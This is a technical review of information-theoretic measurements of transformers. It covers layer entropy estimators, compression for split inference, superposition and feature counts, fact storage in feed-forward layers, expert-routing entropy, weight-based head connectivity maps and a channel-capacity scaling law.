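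The fall could also be an artifact of the estimator. The formula in the paper adds up probability densities without multiplying by the area of each cell. If the calculation did the same on a grid with a fixed number of points, the result would depend on the size of the activations. Making both values ten times larger would divide the joint density, and therefore the estimate, by 100, but would not change the true mutual information. The activations in this model do grow with depth, and Fernando and Guitchounts note that the fall coincides with that growth. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread before estimating would test this explanation.

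Estimates for individual coordinates, even perfect ones, can't be added up to describe the whole vector. If a block swaps two independent coordinates, neither coordinate's old value gives any information about its new value, so both estimates are 0 even though the block has lost no information. The sum can also be too high, because if 100 coordinates all carry the same bit, that bit is counted 100 times. The residual stream has no natural set of axes, so the coordinates a researcher reads out are not necessarily the right units.

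### A bandwidth for each layer

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measured how varied a layer's vectors are across texts. An autoencoder is a network that converts an input into a code and then reconstructs the input from it. Theirs multiplies a vector of 2,048 numbers by a matrix to get 8,192 numbers, replaces each with 0 or 1 according to its sign, and rebuilds the vector with another matrix. Training penalises reconstruction errors, the entropy of the bits and the correlations between them. If bit $i$ is 1 in a fraction $p_i$ of texts, the entropy of the code is at most

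$$\sum_i \big[-p_i\log_2 p_i-(1-p_i)\log_2(1-p_i)\big],$$

with equality if the bits are independent. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the second term.

Cho and colleagues collected 262,144 texts and recorded the vectors in Llama 3.2-1B at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. They used a separate autoencoder for each layer and position. The estimated entropy grew with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. Deeper layers reached higher values and levelled off later, but every estimate was below 700 bits. Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth, which limits how much of the preceding text its vectors can contain.

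Even if the levelling off is real, it does not establish a channel capacity, because capacity is a maximum over all possible inputs and this experiment used one collection of texts. The vectors might also stop becoming more varied because the 512th and 1,024th tokens of ordinary texts appear in similar kinds of context. The exact vector at the last position of a text identifies the text, so if each token adds 3 bits on average, the vector after 1,024 tokens has an entropy of about 3,000 bits. An estimate below 700 bits then describes how many bits the autoencoder, which discards detail, needs for an approximate copy. In a related compression test, the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed vectors ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 at the standard settings.

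The sum over bits can also be too high, because removing pairwise correlations does not make bits independent. For example, two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or are pairwise uncorrelated, so their entropies sum to 3 bits, but their joint entropy is 2 bits. The observed entropy of 262,144 texts cannot exceed 18 bits, so it cannot be used to check whether the sum is too high.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on artificial vectors made by switching up to 512 fixed directions on or off at random, and it recovered the correct entropy. This is an easy case because the bits really are independent. They also fed the model random sequences of two tokens, whose entropy they knew, and the estimates did not exceed the true values. They acknowledge that the second test is weak, because a low estimate could mean either that the vector lacks the information or that the autoencoder missed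 it.

One of their results shows how far this quantity can diverge from predictive information. They gave the model film-review snippets to label as positive or negative, preceded by up to eight labelled examples. As they added examples, the model's labels became more accurate, but the entropy of the vectors at the last position fell. This may be because prompts with the same answer produced more similar vectors.

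### The cost of sending a layer to another device

Engineers sometimes split a model across two devices, such as a phone that runs the first few blocks and a data centre that runs the rest. The phone must then send the residual stream vectors for all positions. In this case the data processing inequality does apply, so an ideal code for a later layer never needs more bits than an ideal code for an earlier one. But in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) found that later layers needed more bits in practice.

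They split GPT-2 small between two devices after block 3, 6 or 9 and trained the model with a learned compression method. The method rounds each coordinate to a whole number and first sends a short summary of the vectors. Both devices use this summary to compute a Gaussian distribution for each coordinate, and a value with probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits to send. Training minimises a weighted sum of the number of bits and the error in predicting text, a trade-off studied in rate-distortion theory.

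| Split after block | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 144 | 20.8 |
| 6 | 356 | 20.9 |
| 9 | 433 | 21.0 |
| No compression | 12,288 | 20.7 |

The method saves over 96% of the bits at every split, but the vectors after block 9 need three times as many bits as those after block 3, even with slightly worse predictions. Extra information about the text can't explain this difference, because the phone could send the text in at most 15.6 bits per token with GPT-2's vocabulary, and the data centre could recompute any layer exactly from it. Almost all of the 144 to 433 bits per token are therefore needed only because the code is limited.

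De Andrade and colleagues describe that price with usable information, where the family $\mathcal V$ now contains the probability models that the code can use:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T) = H(T) + G_{\mathcal V}(T).$$

$H(T)$ is the layer's true entropy, and $G_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the extra description length when the layer is encoded with the best model in the family $\mathcal V$. Only $G_{\mathcal V}(T)$ can rise with depth.

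They give two reasons why it does. One is that the vectors spread out. If a layer has $K$ coordinates in total with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then rounding to whole numbers gives approximately

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T) \le \tfrac12\log_2\big((2\pi e)^K|\Sigma|\big).$$

Doubling every coordinate adds no information, but it raises this bound by one bit per coordinate, or 768 bits per token. The other reason is that deeper vectors have a more complex distribution, which is harder to learn from limited examples. The measured complexity rose from 1.2 after block 3 to 13.5 after block 9. This explanation also fits the finding that a more elaborate code, which could use the vectors at earlier positions, needed about 20% more bits after block 6 for the same perplexity.

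Across four models, the number of bits had an average correlation of 0.96 with the spread of the vectors and 0.97 with their complexity. These correlations are limited evidence of a relationship, because they come from a handful of split points per model, and any two quantities that rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly. The comparison with ResNet-34, an image classifier that uses convolutions instead of attention, is more informative. Between an early and a late split, the number of bits per pixel in ResNet-34 fell from 4.75 to 1.20, and the spread and complexity of its vectors fell too. In a vision transformer, the number of bits per pixel rose from 2.35 to 5.15.

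### Information that the estimator misses

The main objection to all these layer curves is that a decoder or estimator may miss information that the model still uses, as InfoRidge's last layer clearly shows. Estimators can be checked at the last layer, where the model's accuracy sets a minimum for the information about the target. An estimate far below this minimum means the estimator is unreliable there and possibly elsewhere.

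For earlier layers, researchers can train a separate decoder on each layer's vectors and test it on new texts. If the decoder predicts the target well where the logit lens fails, the information is present in a different form. As with the syntax probes, the result depends on how powerful the decoder is, so it helps to compare decoders of several sizes.

The model's later blocks are the most relevant decoder of a residual stream vector. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The key of the cabinet" but replaces the vector at "cabinet" after block 5 with the one from "The keys of the cabinet". If the prediction changes from "is" to "are", later blocks use the information about grammatical number at that position, regardless of any estimator's result. If the prediction stays the same, the vector may still contain that information, because later heads could read the number directly from the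 position of "key".

The split model provides a similar test of all positions at once, since its later blocks receive only the compressed message. Compressing to 356 bits per token after block 6 kept perplexity within 0.2 of the uncompressed model's. That figure is an upper limit on the information those blocks need, and it applies to a model that training had adapted to the compression.

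## Feed-forward layers, experts and features that share dimensions

A feed-forward layer can re-encode information at each position so that later components can use it, as in the earlier example of a layer that computes whether two bits differ. It can also supply associations stored in its weights during training, for instance by adding a vector that makes "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is". Because it moves no information between positions, it makes little sense to measure how much it transmits, as researchers do for attention heads. The relevant quantities are therefore how many features the layer's vectors can represent and how many associations its weights can hold.

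### Two features in one dimension

A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog" or "is written in French". Researchers often model each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's vectors. A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than 768 features if their directions aren't all perpendicular. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

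The smallest example comes from a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network has a single dimension for both. It stores

$$h = f_1 - f_2,$$

and a decoder estimates $f_1$ as $\max(h,0)$ and $f_2$ as $\max(-h,0)$. Both estimates are correct unless both features are present. In that case they cancel, $h$ is 0, and the decoder misses both. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the total expected squared error, or risk, is $2p^2$. The alternative is to use the dimension for $f_1$ alone and always guess that $f_2$ is absent, which has a risk of $p$. At $p=0.05$, sharing gives a risk of 0.005 and dropping a feature gives 0.05. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half.

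The comparison looks similar when measured in bits. At $p=0.05$, the two features have a joint entropy of 0.573 bits. The shared number keeps 0.548 bits of this, while a dimension used for only one feature keeps 0.286 bits.

The result depends on the decoder, because superposition is a matter of usable information. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore miss much of a feature that a simple nonlinear function recovers almost perfectly. The number $f_1+2f_2$ would preserve both features exactly, but no single linear function followed by a ReLU can recover $f_1$ from it.

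For larger sets of features, the width a layer needs depends on the decoder. If $k$ features can be active at once, recovering every combination with a single linear map requires a width that grows nearly as $k^2$, while a procedure that searches for a sparse solution requires a width roughly proportional to $k$. Attention heads read the residual stream through linear maps, so the near-quadratic requirement may matter more inside a transformer.

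### Counting effective features

In a trained network nobody knows the features in advance. A common way to estimate them is to train a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the result into a count. They add up how strongly each dictionary feature is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all features to get its share $p_i$. The number of effective features is

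$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

For three features with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.04 nats and $F$ is about 2.8. If the shares were equal, $F$ would be 3. $F$ is calculated in the same way as the effective number of tokens in a row of attention weights. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons, $N$, gives the measure of superposition, which is 1.41 for these three features in two neurons.

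$F$ is better understood as an index of how evenly a layer uses its features than as the smallest number of neurons that could encode them without interference. The second description, from Bereska and colleagues, is too strong because three features that vary independently need three perpendicular directions to avoid interference, whatever their shares. $F$ also ignores how often features occur together. In the two-feature example, the shares are equal and $F$ is 2 whether $p$ is 0.05 or 0.5, but at 0.5 the decoder does no better than always guessing the average.

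Bereska and colleagues tested their feature count on 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons. The weights of these networks show directly how the features overlap, which provides a reference value. The count from a sparse autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with this reference. They also varied the size of the autoencoder's dictionary from half to 16 times the number of neurons. The count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on activity was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer ones. They therefore recommend comparing counts only between networks measured with the same settings.

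Their measurements of Pythia-70M, a small language model, show the difficulty with absolute numbers. In the feed-forward layer they label MLP 1, about 21,000 dictionary features were active at least sometimes. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for that layer, but its plot of all layers shows about 10,000. Feed-forward layers had the most effective features and attention the fewest, and this comparison is probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

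In small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences, by contrast, the number of effective features never exceeded the number of dimensions as the experimenters forced the models' vectors into fewer dimensions. Further compression ruined performance. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these tasks use most of their features on most inputs. That would fit the two-feature example, where sharing a dimension stops helping when features are common.

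### Overlapping codes

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is the usual explanation, but not the only one. For example, two neurons can represent two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are as many dimensions as features and the features don't interfere with each other.

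Coding theory offers a more general explanation, in which each feature corresponds to a set of neurons and different sets can overlap. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) call this feature channel coding in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. To compute "$x_3$ and $x_{11}$", a network gives both inputs positive weights on the same set of neurons. Each neuron in the set subtracts a threshold from the sum and applies a ReLU, so it becomes active only if both inputs are on. Another feature whose set shares one or two of these neurons adds some noise, but the next layer can still detect which full set is active.

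They found this structure in a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output that had learned to detect whether at least one of eight specified pairs of inputs was on. The code for the pair $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ consisted of six neurons, one of which, neuron 4, also belonged to the codes of three other pairs. The inputs $x_3$ and $x_4$ do not form a pair. When both are on, only two neurons receive positive weights from both, so the false signal is much weaker than the signal from a real pair. Other neurons, with negative weights to the output, help to cancel the false signal.

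The network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, enough to give each pair its own neuron, but it used overlapping codes. Polysemantic neurons can therefore arise without a shortage of neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones.

The weights alone were enough to recover what the network computed. For each input, a simple algorithm looked for the other input whose weights had the most similar absolute values. In networks that had enough training data to learn their task well, the algorithm almost always found all the pairs. But it assumes that the inputs come in pairs, and no one knows nearly that much about a language model's feed-forward layer. In a harder task with groups of four inputs, training errors appeared once there were as many groups as hidden neurons, for layers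 of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. So in that experiment, overlapping codes did not let the network handle many more features than neurons without error.

Noise is another possible reason for overlap. Dropout sets a random fraction of neurons to zero at each training step. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, point out that a code without redundancy loses information at every layer with dropout. If each of ten layers drops 10% of its neurons, about 35% of the original capacity remains. An ideal error-correcting code could preserve 90% of the capacity through all ten layers, but only by spreading each feature over several neurons.

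This spreading should leave room for fewer features. Consistent with this, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half. A network can therefore have both more polysemantic neurons and less superposition.

Marshall and Kirchner also used entropy to predict how tightly an ideal code could pack features. If a feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value with $H$ bits of entropy, the number of dimensions it needs is

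$$R = 1-S+\frac{-S\log_2 S-(1-S)\log_2(1-S)}{H}.$$

A feature that is active 5% of the time and has 16-bit values needs 0.068 of a dimension, so about 15 such features fit in one. The formula behind this estimate fitted published results from toy networks fairly well. It assumes that hidden neurons have the same precision as the input values, which gives each dimension a definite capacity.

### Facts stored in the weights

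A feed-forward layer that stored one fact per neuron would waste most of its weights. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights. Specifying one token from the vocabulary takes 15.6 bits, so if each weight held one bit, the layer could store the answers to about 300,000 questions instead of 3,072.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, constructed a layer that shares its neurons among facts. Each fact links a key vector $k_t$, such as one for "capital of France", to a value vector $v_t$, such as one for "Paris". For an input $x$, the layer's output is approximately

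$$\sum_t v_t\,(k_t\cdot x)^2.$$

If all vectors have length 1 and $x$ is one of the keys, its value gets a weight of 1. A key whose dot product with $x$ is 0.1 adds its value with a weight of only 0.01. But thousands of these small contributions can add up, and they limit how many facts fit. For $F$ facts, a vector width of $d$ and $m$ neurons, the score of the right value exceeds that of any wrong one by at least

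$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and the vectors are spread evenly over all directions. The number of weights is proportional to $md$, so it has to grow in proportion to $F\log F$. No design can do better than this at a fixed number of bits per weight, because it takes $F\log_2F$ bits to specify which of $F$ values belongs to each of $F$ keys. At limited precision, the construction needs more bits in total by a further logarithmic factor.

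A transformer can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it, because the attention layer mixes in vectors from irrelevant tokens and so supplies only an approximate key. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained fact-storing layers of different widths into a one-layer transformer. Some layers answered every exact key correctly, but the complete transformer still made mistakes until the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers was well above zero. According to the formula, halving the interference takes four times as many weights.

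They also replaced a feed-forward layer with one that stored a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a test that checks both changed and unchanged facts, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. However, the transformer had learned to rely on that one layer for its facts, and nobody has shown that facts are so neatly separated in a large language model.

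For a measurement in bits, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small Llama-style models to memorise 262,144 random pairs. Each pair links a key to one of 512 values and takes 9 bits, for a total of 2.36 million. They compared a normal model with versions in which some weights kept their random starting values:

| What stayed random | Accuracy | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
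|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Query and key matrices | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| The whole pattern of attention weights | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Feed-forward layers | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

The paper's text swaps two of these labels, but the accuracies and parameter counts confirm the values given here. Keeping the feed-forward layers random did by far the most damage. The 2.98 is only a minimum for the normal model, because that model had learned every pair and might have learned more if given more pairs.

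The estimate of 1.13 bits per parameter, by contrast, is probably too high. Dong and colleagues multiply the total number of bits by the accuracy, which is like subtracting the errors from the number of bits sent over Shannon's noisy line. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 19% guarantees only 0.67 bits per parameter, though the model's full probabilities could contain more information.

Keeping the query and key matrices random lost 31% of the pairs, although these matrices have only 8% of the parameters. By the study's own count, the loss is 11 bits for each weight that stayed random, which is too many to assign to those weights. It seems more likely that trained queries and keys help the other weights store pairs. Dong and colleagues also conclude that attention and feed-forward layers work together on memorisation.

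Other experiments suggest that models don't need feed-forward layers to store facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that complete models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, even when they had no feed-forward layers. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found that the width needed to memorise random facts grew only with the logarithm of their number. At fixed precision, the attention and feed-forward weights would then grow too slowly to keep holding all the facts, so the embedding table, which grew with the data, must hold an increasing share.

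### What the choice of experts reveals

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router selects a few experts (alternative feed-forward networks) for each token. Because the selection is discrete, researchers can measure its entropy without binning or adding noise. If the router is deterministic, this entropy equals the mutual information between the selection and the text.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, measured the entropy of expert selections in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. Each layer has 35,960 possible selections, so the entropy can be at most 15.1 bits per layer and 363 bits in total. The measured entropies of the layers added up to 206 bits per token. This sum is an upper limit on the joint entropy, because selections in different layers share information.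 The first seven layers or so shared a lot of information with one another, while those around layer 11 shared less with the rest. The exact amounts are uncertain, because two layers have about 1.3 billion possible pairs of selections, far more than the 100 million tokens used to train the decoders.

Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary takes at most 17.6 bits, so 206 bits is more than enough. To test how well tokens could be recovered in practice, Nuriyev and Kulp trained decoders that received only the selected experts. A decoder that treated each token separately identified 63.1% of them correctly. A transformer that received the selections for 32 consecutive tokens identified 91.2% correctly on new text. Some of that improvement may arise because a decoder that has identified most of a sentence can guess some of the remaining words.

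If a company spreads a model's experts over several machines, someone who can observe which machines are active may therefore be able to reconstruct private text. Replacing some of the expert selections with random ones made the reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it.

### What routing entropy leaves out

Researchers use "routing entropy" for more than one quantity. *MoRE* (2026) computes it from each expert's share of all tokens, divided by its maximum, so the value is 1 when every expert has the same load. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) separates this from the router's uncertainty about a single token. With $X$ as the token's vector and $Z$ as an expert drawn from the router's probabilities,

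$$I(X;Z) = H(Z)-H(Z\mid X).$$

Suppose there are four experts:

| What the router does | Entropy of expert use, $H(Z)$ | Uncertainty for one token, $H(Z\mid X)$ | Information about the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always selects the same expert | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Selects an expert at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Sends four equally common kinds of token to different experts | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

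An even load is therefore compatible with a router that ignores the text completely.

None of these quantities depends on what the experts compute. If all four experts had identical weights, the router's choice in the last row would still carry 2 bits about each token, but it would not affect the output. A router that always selects the same expert has zero entropy, even if that expert has a large effect on the output. The entropy also does not distinguish selected experts that provide the same information from those whose information is useful only in combination.

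This limits what one can conclude from differences between kinds of text. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses the measure to describe how widely a model spreads each language over its experts. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found the lowest entropy for test items about grammar and the highest, in most layers, for items about syntax, and interprets this as a difference in routing strategy. But low entropy does not show that the selected experts specialise in grammar, because the model may use the same experts for everything else. A set of test items that repeats a few words would also tend to have low entropy. To test for specialisation, researchers could make the router select different experts and check whether predictions get worse for grammar in particular.

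## Treating the whole network as one communication system

Researchers have described a complete transformer as a communication system in at least four different senses. Wang uses the weights to map which components could pass information to which others. Ouyang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Noisy Channels*, fit a formula from radio engineering to the test losses of many models. Bai treats text generation as a channel whose output becomes part of its next input. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe training as lossy compression of text. Murphy's bottlenecks on every head and the lower bounds from message passing use similar language, but they concern what attention carries between positions. The four whole-network accounts fill in Shannon's parts as follows:

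| Account | Source | Channel | Noise | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Missing, because the method uses weights and no texts | The direct path from one component to a later one | Missing | The later component |
| Ouyang and colleagues | The input text, though the "signal" is the number of training tokens | The model | A fitted function of model size and training tokens | The output text |
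| Bai | The prompt | The model, generating one token at a time | The random choice of each token | Whoever gets the generated text |
| Conklin and colleagues | The preceding text | The layers that turn text into vectors | Missing in the model, though the estimator blurs the vectors | Missing; the text that actually follows takes its place |

### From composition scores to a map of connections

Suppose an earlier head adds the vector $Wx$ to the residual stream, where $W=W_OW_V$ and $x$ is the weighted average of the vectors it attends to. A later head with $R=W_Q^\top W_K$ computes its attention score from the vector $h_1$ at the receiving position and the vector $h_2$ at the source. Let $\bar h_2$ be everything in $h_2$ except the earlier head's contribution. Then, apart from a constant scale,

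$$h_1^\top R\,h_2 = h_1^\top R\,\bar h_2 + h_1^\top (RW)\,x.$$

The earlier head can directly affect the later head's keys only through the product $RW$. If this product is zero, it has no such effect on any prompt. Elhage and colleagues therefore defined a composition score from the size of the product:

$$C=\frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the denominator stops large weights from raising the score by themselves. The earlier head can also affect the later head's queries or values. For queries, $R$ is transposed, and for values, $R$ is the later head's $W_OW_V$.

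Elhage and colleagues applied the score to pairs of heads in small models without feed-forward layers. Wang applies the same formula to any component that writes to the residual stream and any later one that reads from it, and calls the result the coupling coefficient, $C$. The embedding table counts as a writer and the unembedding matrix as a reader. A neuron in a feed-forward layer reads along one direction and writes along another, so for two neurons $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads.

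For larger matrices, the singular value decomposition shows what $C$ measures. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared weight on its $k$-th input direction, $q_l$ the writer's share on its $l$-th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ the angle between the two. Then

$$C^2=\sum_{k,l}p_k\,q_l\cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

The products $p_kq_l$ add up to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. The squared cosines between a random direction and 768 perpendicular axes also add up to one, so each averages 1/768. Randomly rotating one component's directions therefore gives a chance level of exactly 1/768 for the average of $C^2$, whatever the singular values are, and a typical $C$ of $\sqrt{1/768}\approx0.036$.

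Two components have a high coefficient only if they concentrate on the same few directions, so a high coefficient does not mean they can pass a lot of information. Two neurons with perfectly matched directions have $C=1$ but share only one number. Two heads that match perfectly along 64 equally weighted directions could share 64 numbers, but their coefficient is only $\sqrt{1/64}=0.125$. If a writer and a reader both use all 768 directions equally, the reader picks up everything the writer writes, but $C$ is 0.036, the same as chance. Wang intends this, because such a pair shows no selective alignment.

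### How far trained heads are from chance

Wang computed the coefficients for seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The GPT-2 small map takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. For each pair of heads, Wang compared $C^2$ with the average and spread expected under random rotation, and counted pairs more than two standard deviations away. In GPT-2 small:

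| How the earlier head could affect the later one | Far above chance | Far below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Through its keys | 55% | 34% |
| Through its queries | 61% | 27% |
| Through its values | 25% | 65% |

In each model, 70–89% of head pairs were far from chance, averaged over keys, queries and values. In randomly initialised models, only 2–3% were far from chance on either side. In Pythia-160m, 61% of the key connections were far above chance after 1,000 training steps, and none were far below. Connections far below chance, which Wang calls avoidant, appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept becoming more common until the end of training.

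These shares show that training aligns heads systematically, but not that the alignment is strong. If two heads each weighted their 64 directions equally, Wang's formula for the spread would put the two-standard-deviation line at $C=0.0368$, against a chance level of 0.0361. Even 16 standard deviations, the median for GPT-2's key connections above the line, would be only 0.042. Real heads weight their directions unequally, which widens the spread, so their coefficients differ from chance by more than this.

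To choose the links in the map, Wang compares the coefficient for each pair of heads with the typical coefficient for pairs of the same kind and the same separation in layers. Wang doesn't use the comparison with random weights for this because trained weights are expected to be far from random. The method selects 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links between heads in GPT-2 small. The median selected link spans five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs, so the strongest potential connections are not mainly between neighbouring layers.

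Neuron pairs provide a partial check on whether models use such connections. Of the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, about 14 would be expected to have an absolute cosine above 0.2 by chance, but Wang found 140,927. For the 2,066 pairs at or above 0.5, the median absolute correlation between the two neurons' activity on ordinary text was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. We would expect this higher correlation if the first neuron influenced the second, but two neurons can also be correlated because they respond to the same words.

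### Removing one community of heads

An algorithm for finding densely linked groups divided GPT-2 small's head graph into five communities. One of them, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's known induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence.

To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The first block is unpredictable, but a model can predict the second by copying from its context. The difference in average loss between the two blocks was 12.40 nats. Wang then fixed the output of each of the community's 30 heads at its average value, which removes any information about the prompt but keeps the constant part that later layers have adapted to. This reduced the difference in loss by 94.7%, compared with a median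 of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, and fixing the other 25 members while leaving those five intact destroyed 72.9%. The map had therefore grouped the induction heads with others that copying depends on, without using any text. The result is less clear in some other models:

| Model | Heads in the community | Copying destroyed | Copying destroyed by same-sized random sets from outside it |
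|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 63.5% |

A value above 100% means that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first. Pythia-2.8B's community contains 43% of the model's heads, so it is hard to call it a specific copying circuit. Wang does not count GPT-Neo as evidence because random removals damage that model so much.

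Wang also relied on behaviour to choose which community to remove, by checking where the known induction heads were. The functions of the other four communities are unknown. A stricter comparison would remove the 30 heads that attend most strongly to the token to be copied. If this reduced copying as much as removing the community did, the map would have identified the same heads by a different method. If it reduced copying less, the map would have provided information that behavioural tests miss.

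### Deleting two dimensions

Wang also used the weights to look for directions of the residual stream that many components share. For a unit direction $v$, one can add up its squared coupling with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, along with the embedding and unembedding matrices. This sum is $v^\top Sv$, where

$$S=\sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

and $X$ runs over those matrices. The directions with the largest sums are the leading eigenvectors of $S$. From the top ten, Wang kept the two that were most strongly coupled to position relative to token identity, because induction depends on where a token occurred earlier. Wang then removed these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the final prediction.

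Deleting two positional directions reduced the copying measure by 82–96% in six models, while deleting two random directions reduced it by at most 3%. In Pythia-160m, deleting the top two eigenvectors, chosen without regard to position, reduced it by only 46%, so it matters that the directions are positional.

Deleting the two directions also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. An increase of 1.6 nats, the figure for GPT-2 small, multiplies perplexity by about 5, while 8.1 nats multiplies it by over 3,000. A Pythia model can barely predict text after this deletion, so its failure to copy doesn't show that the two directions are specific to copying. The evidence that they are is stronger in GPT-2 small, where deleting the two directions along which activations vary most destroyed slightly less copying (87.4%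 against 92.3%) but raised the loss on ordinary text by 7.0 nats instead of 1.6. The method also depends partly on activations in the Pythia models, because they have no matrix of position vectors and Wang had to estimate one by running them on random tokens.

Wang writes that the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic". A head that always attends to the start marker can have a high coefficient with a later head and still send it 0 bits about the prompt. Converting any link into bits would require a distribution of prompts and a noise level, which the map doesn't include.

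### The Shannon Scaling Law

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters $N$ and number of training tokens $D$. The best-known ones predict that the loss always falls as either number grows. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to explain cases where the loss falls and then rises again. For instance, if one adds the same relative amount of noise to the weights of successive training snapshots, the loss can fall at first and then rise with more training. Compressing the weights to a few bits each can have the same effect.

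They start from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which extends the earlier formula for one real number to a radio band. A band of width $B$ carries $2B$ independent numbers per second, each with a capacity of $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$, so its capacity is $B\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$ bits per second. The Shannon Scaling Law has the same form:

$$C_{\mathrm{LLM}}=aN^\alpha\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{bD^\beta}{c(DN)^\gamma+dD^\delta+e}\right),\qquad L=\frac{1}{C_{\mathrm{LLM}}}.$$

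$L$ is the test loss. The bandwidth, $aN^\alpha$, depends on the number of parameters $N$, and the signal, $bD^\beta$, depends on the number of training tokens $D$. The denominator is the noise, with one term for the interaction of model and training, one for errors in the data, and a constant. The nine constants $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, $e$, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are fitted to measured losses.

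Ouyang and colleagues fitted it to six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and 16 training snapshots each, and to four OLMo2 models. They disturbed the snapshots in three ways and measured the loss on Wikipedia text:

- They added Gaussian noise to the weights at signal-to-noise ratios from 40 decibels, where the weights have 10,000 times the power of the noise, down to 10 decibels, where they have ten times its power.
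- They quantized the weights, which means rounding them to 4, 3 or 2 bits.
- They fine-tuned the models on mathematics, question answering or code at several learning rates.

The table gives each formula's average $R^2$ for Pythia, the share of the variation in loss that the formula accounts for. The Chinchilla law is a standard formula in which loss only falls. The quantization law adds a penalty that grows with training. The asymmetric law is the researchers' own variant of Chinchilla, with one term that falls with training and one that rises.

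| Disturbance | Shannon law | Asymmetric law | Quantization law | Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.992 | 0.992 | – | 0.968 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.961 | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.529 |
| Quantization | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.892 |
| Fine-tuning, mathematics | 0.936 | 0.896 | 0.637 | 0.449 |
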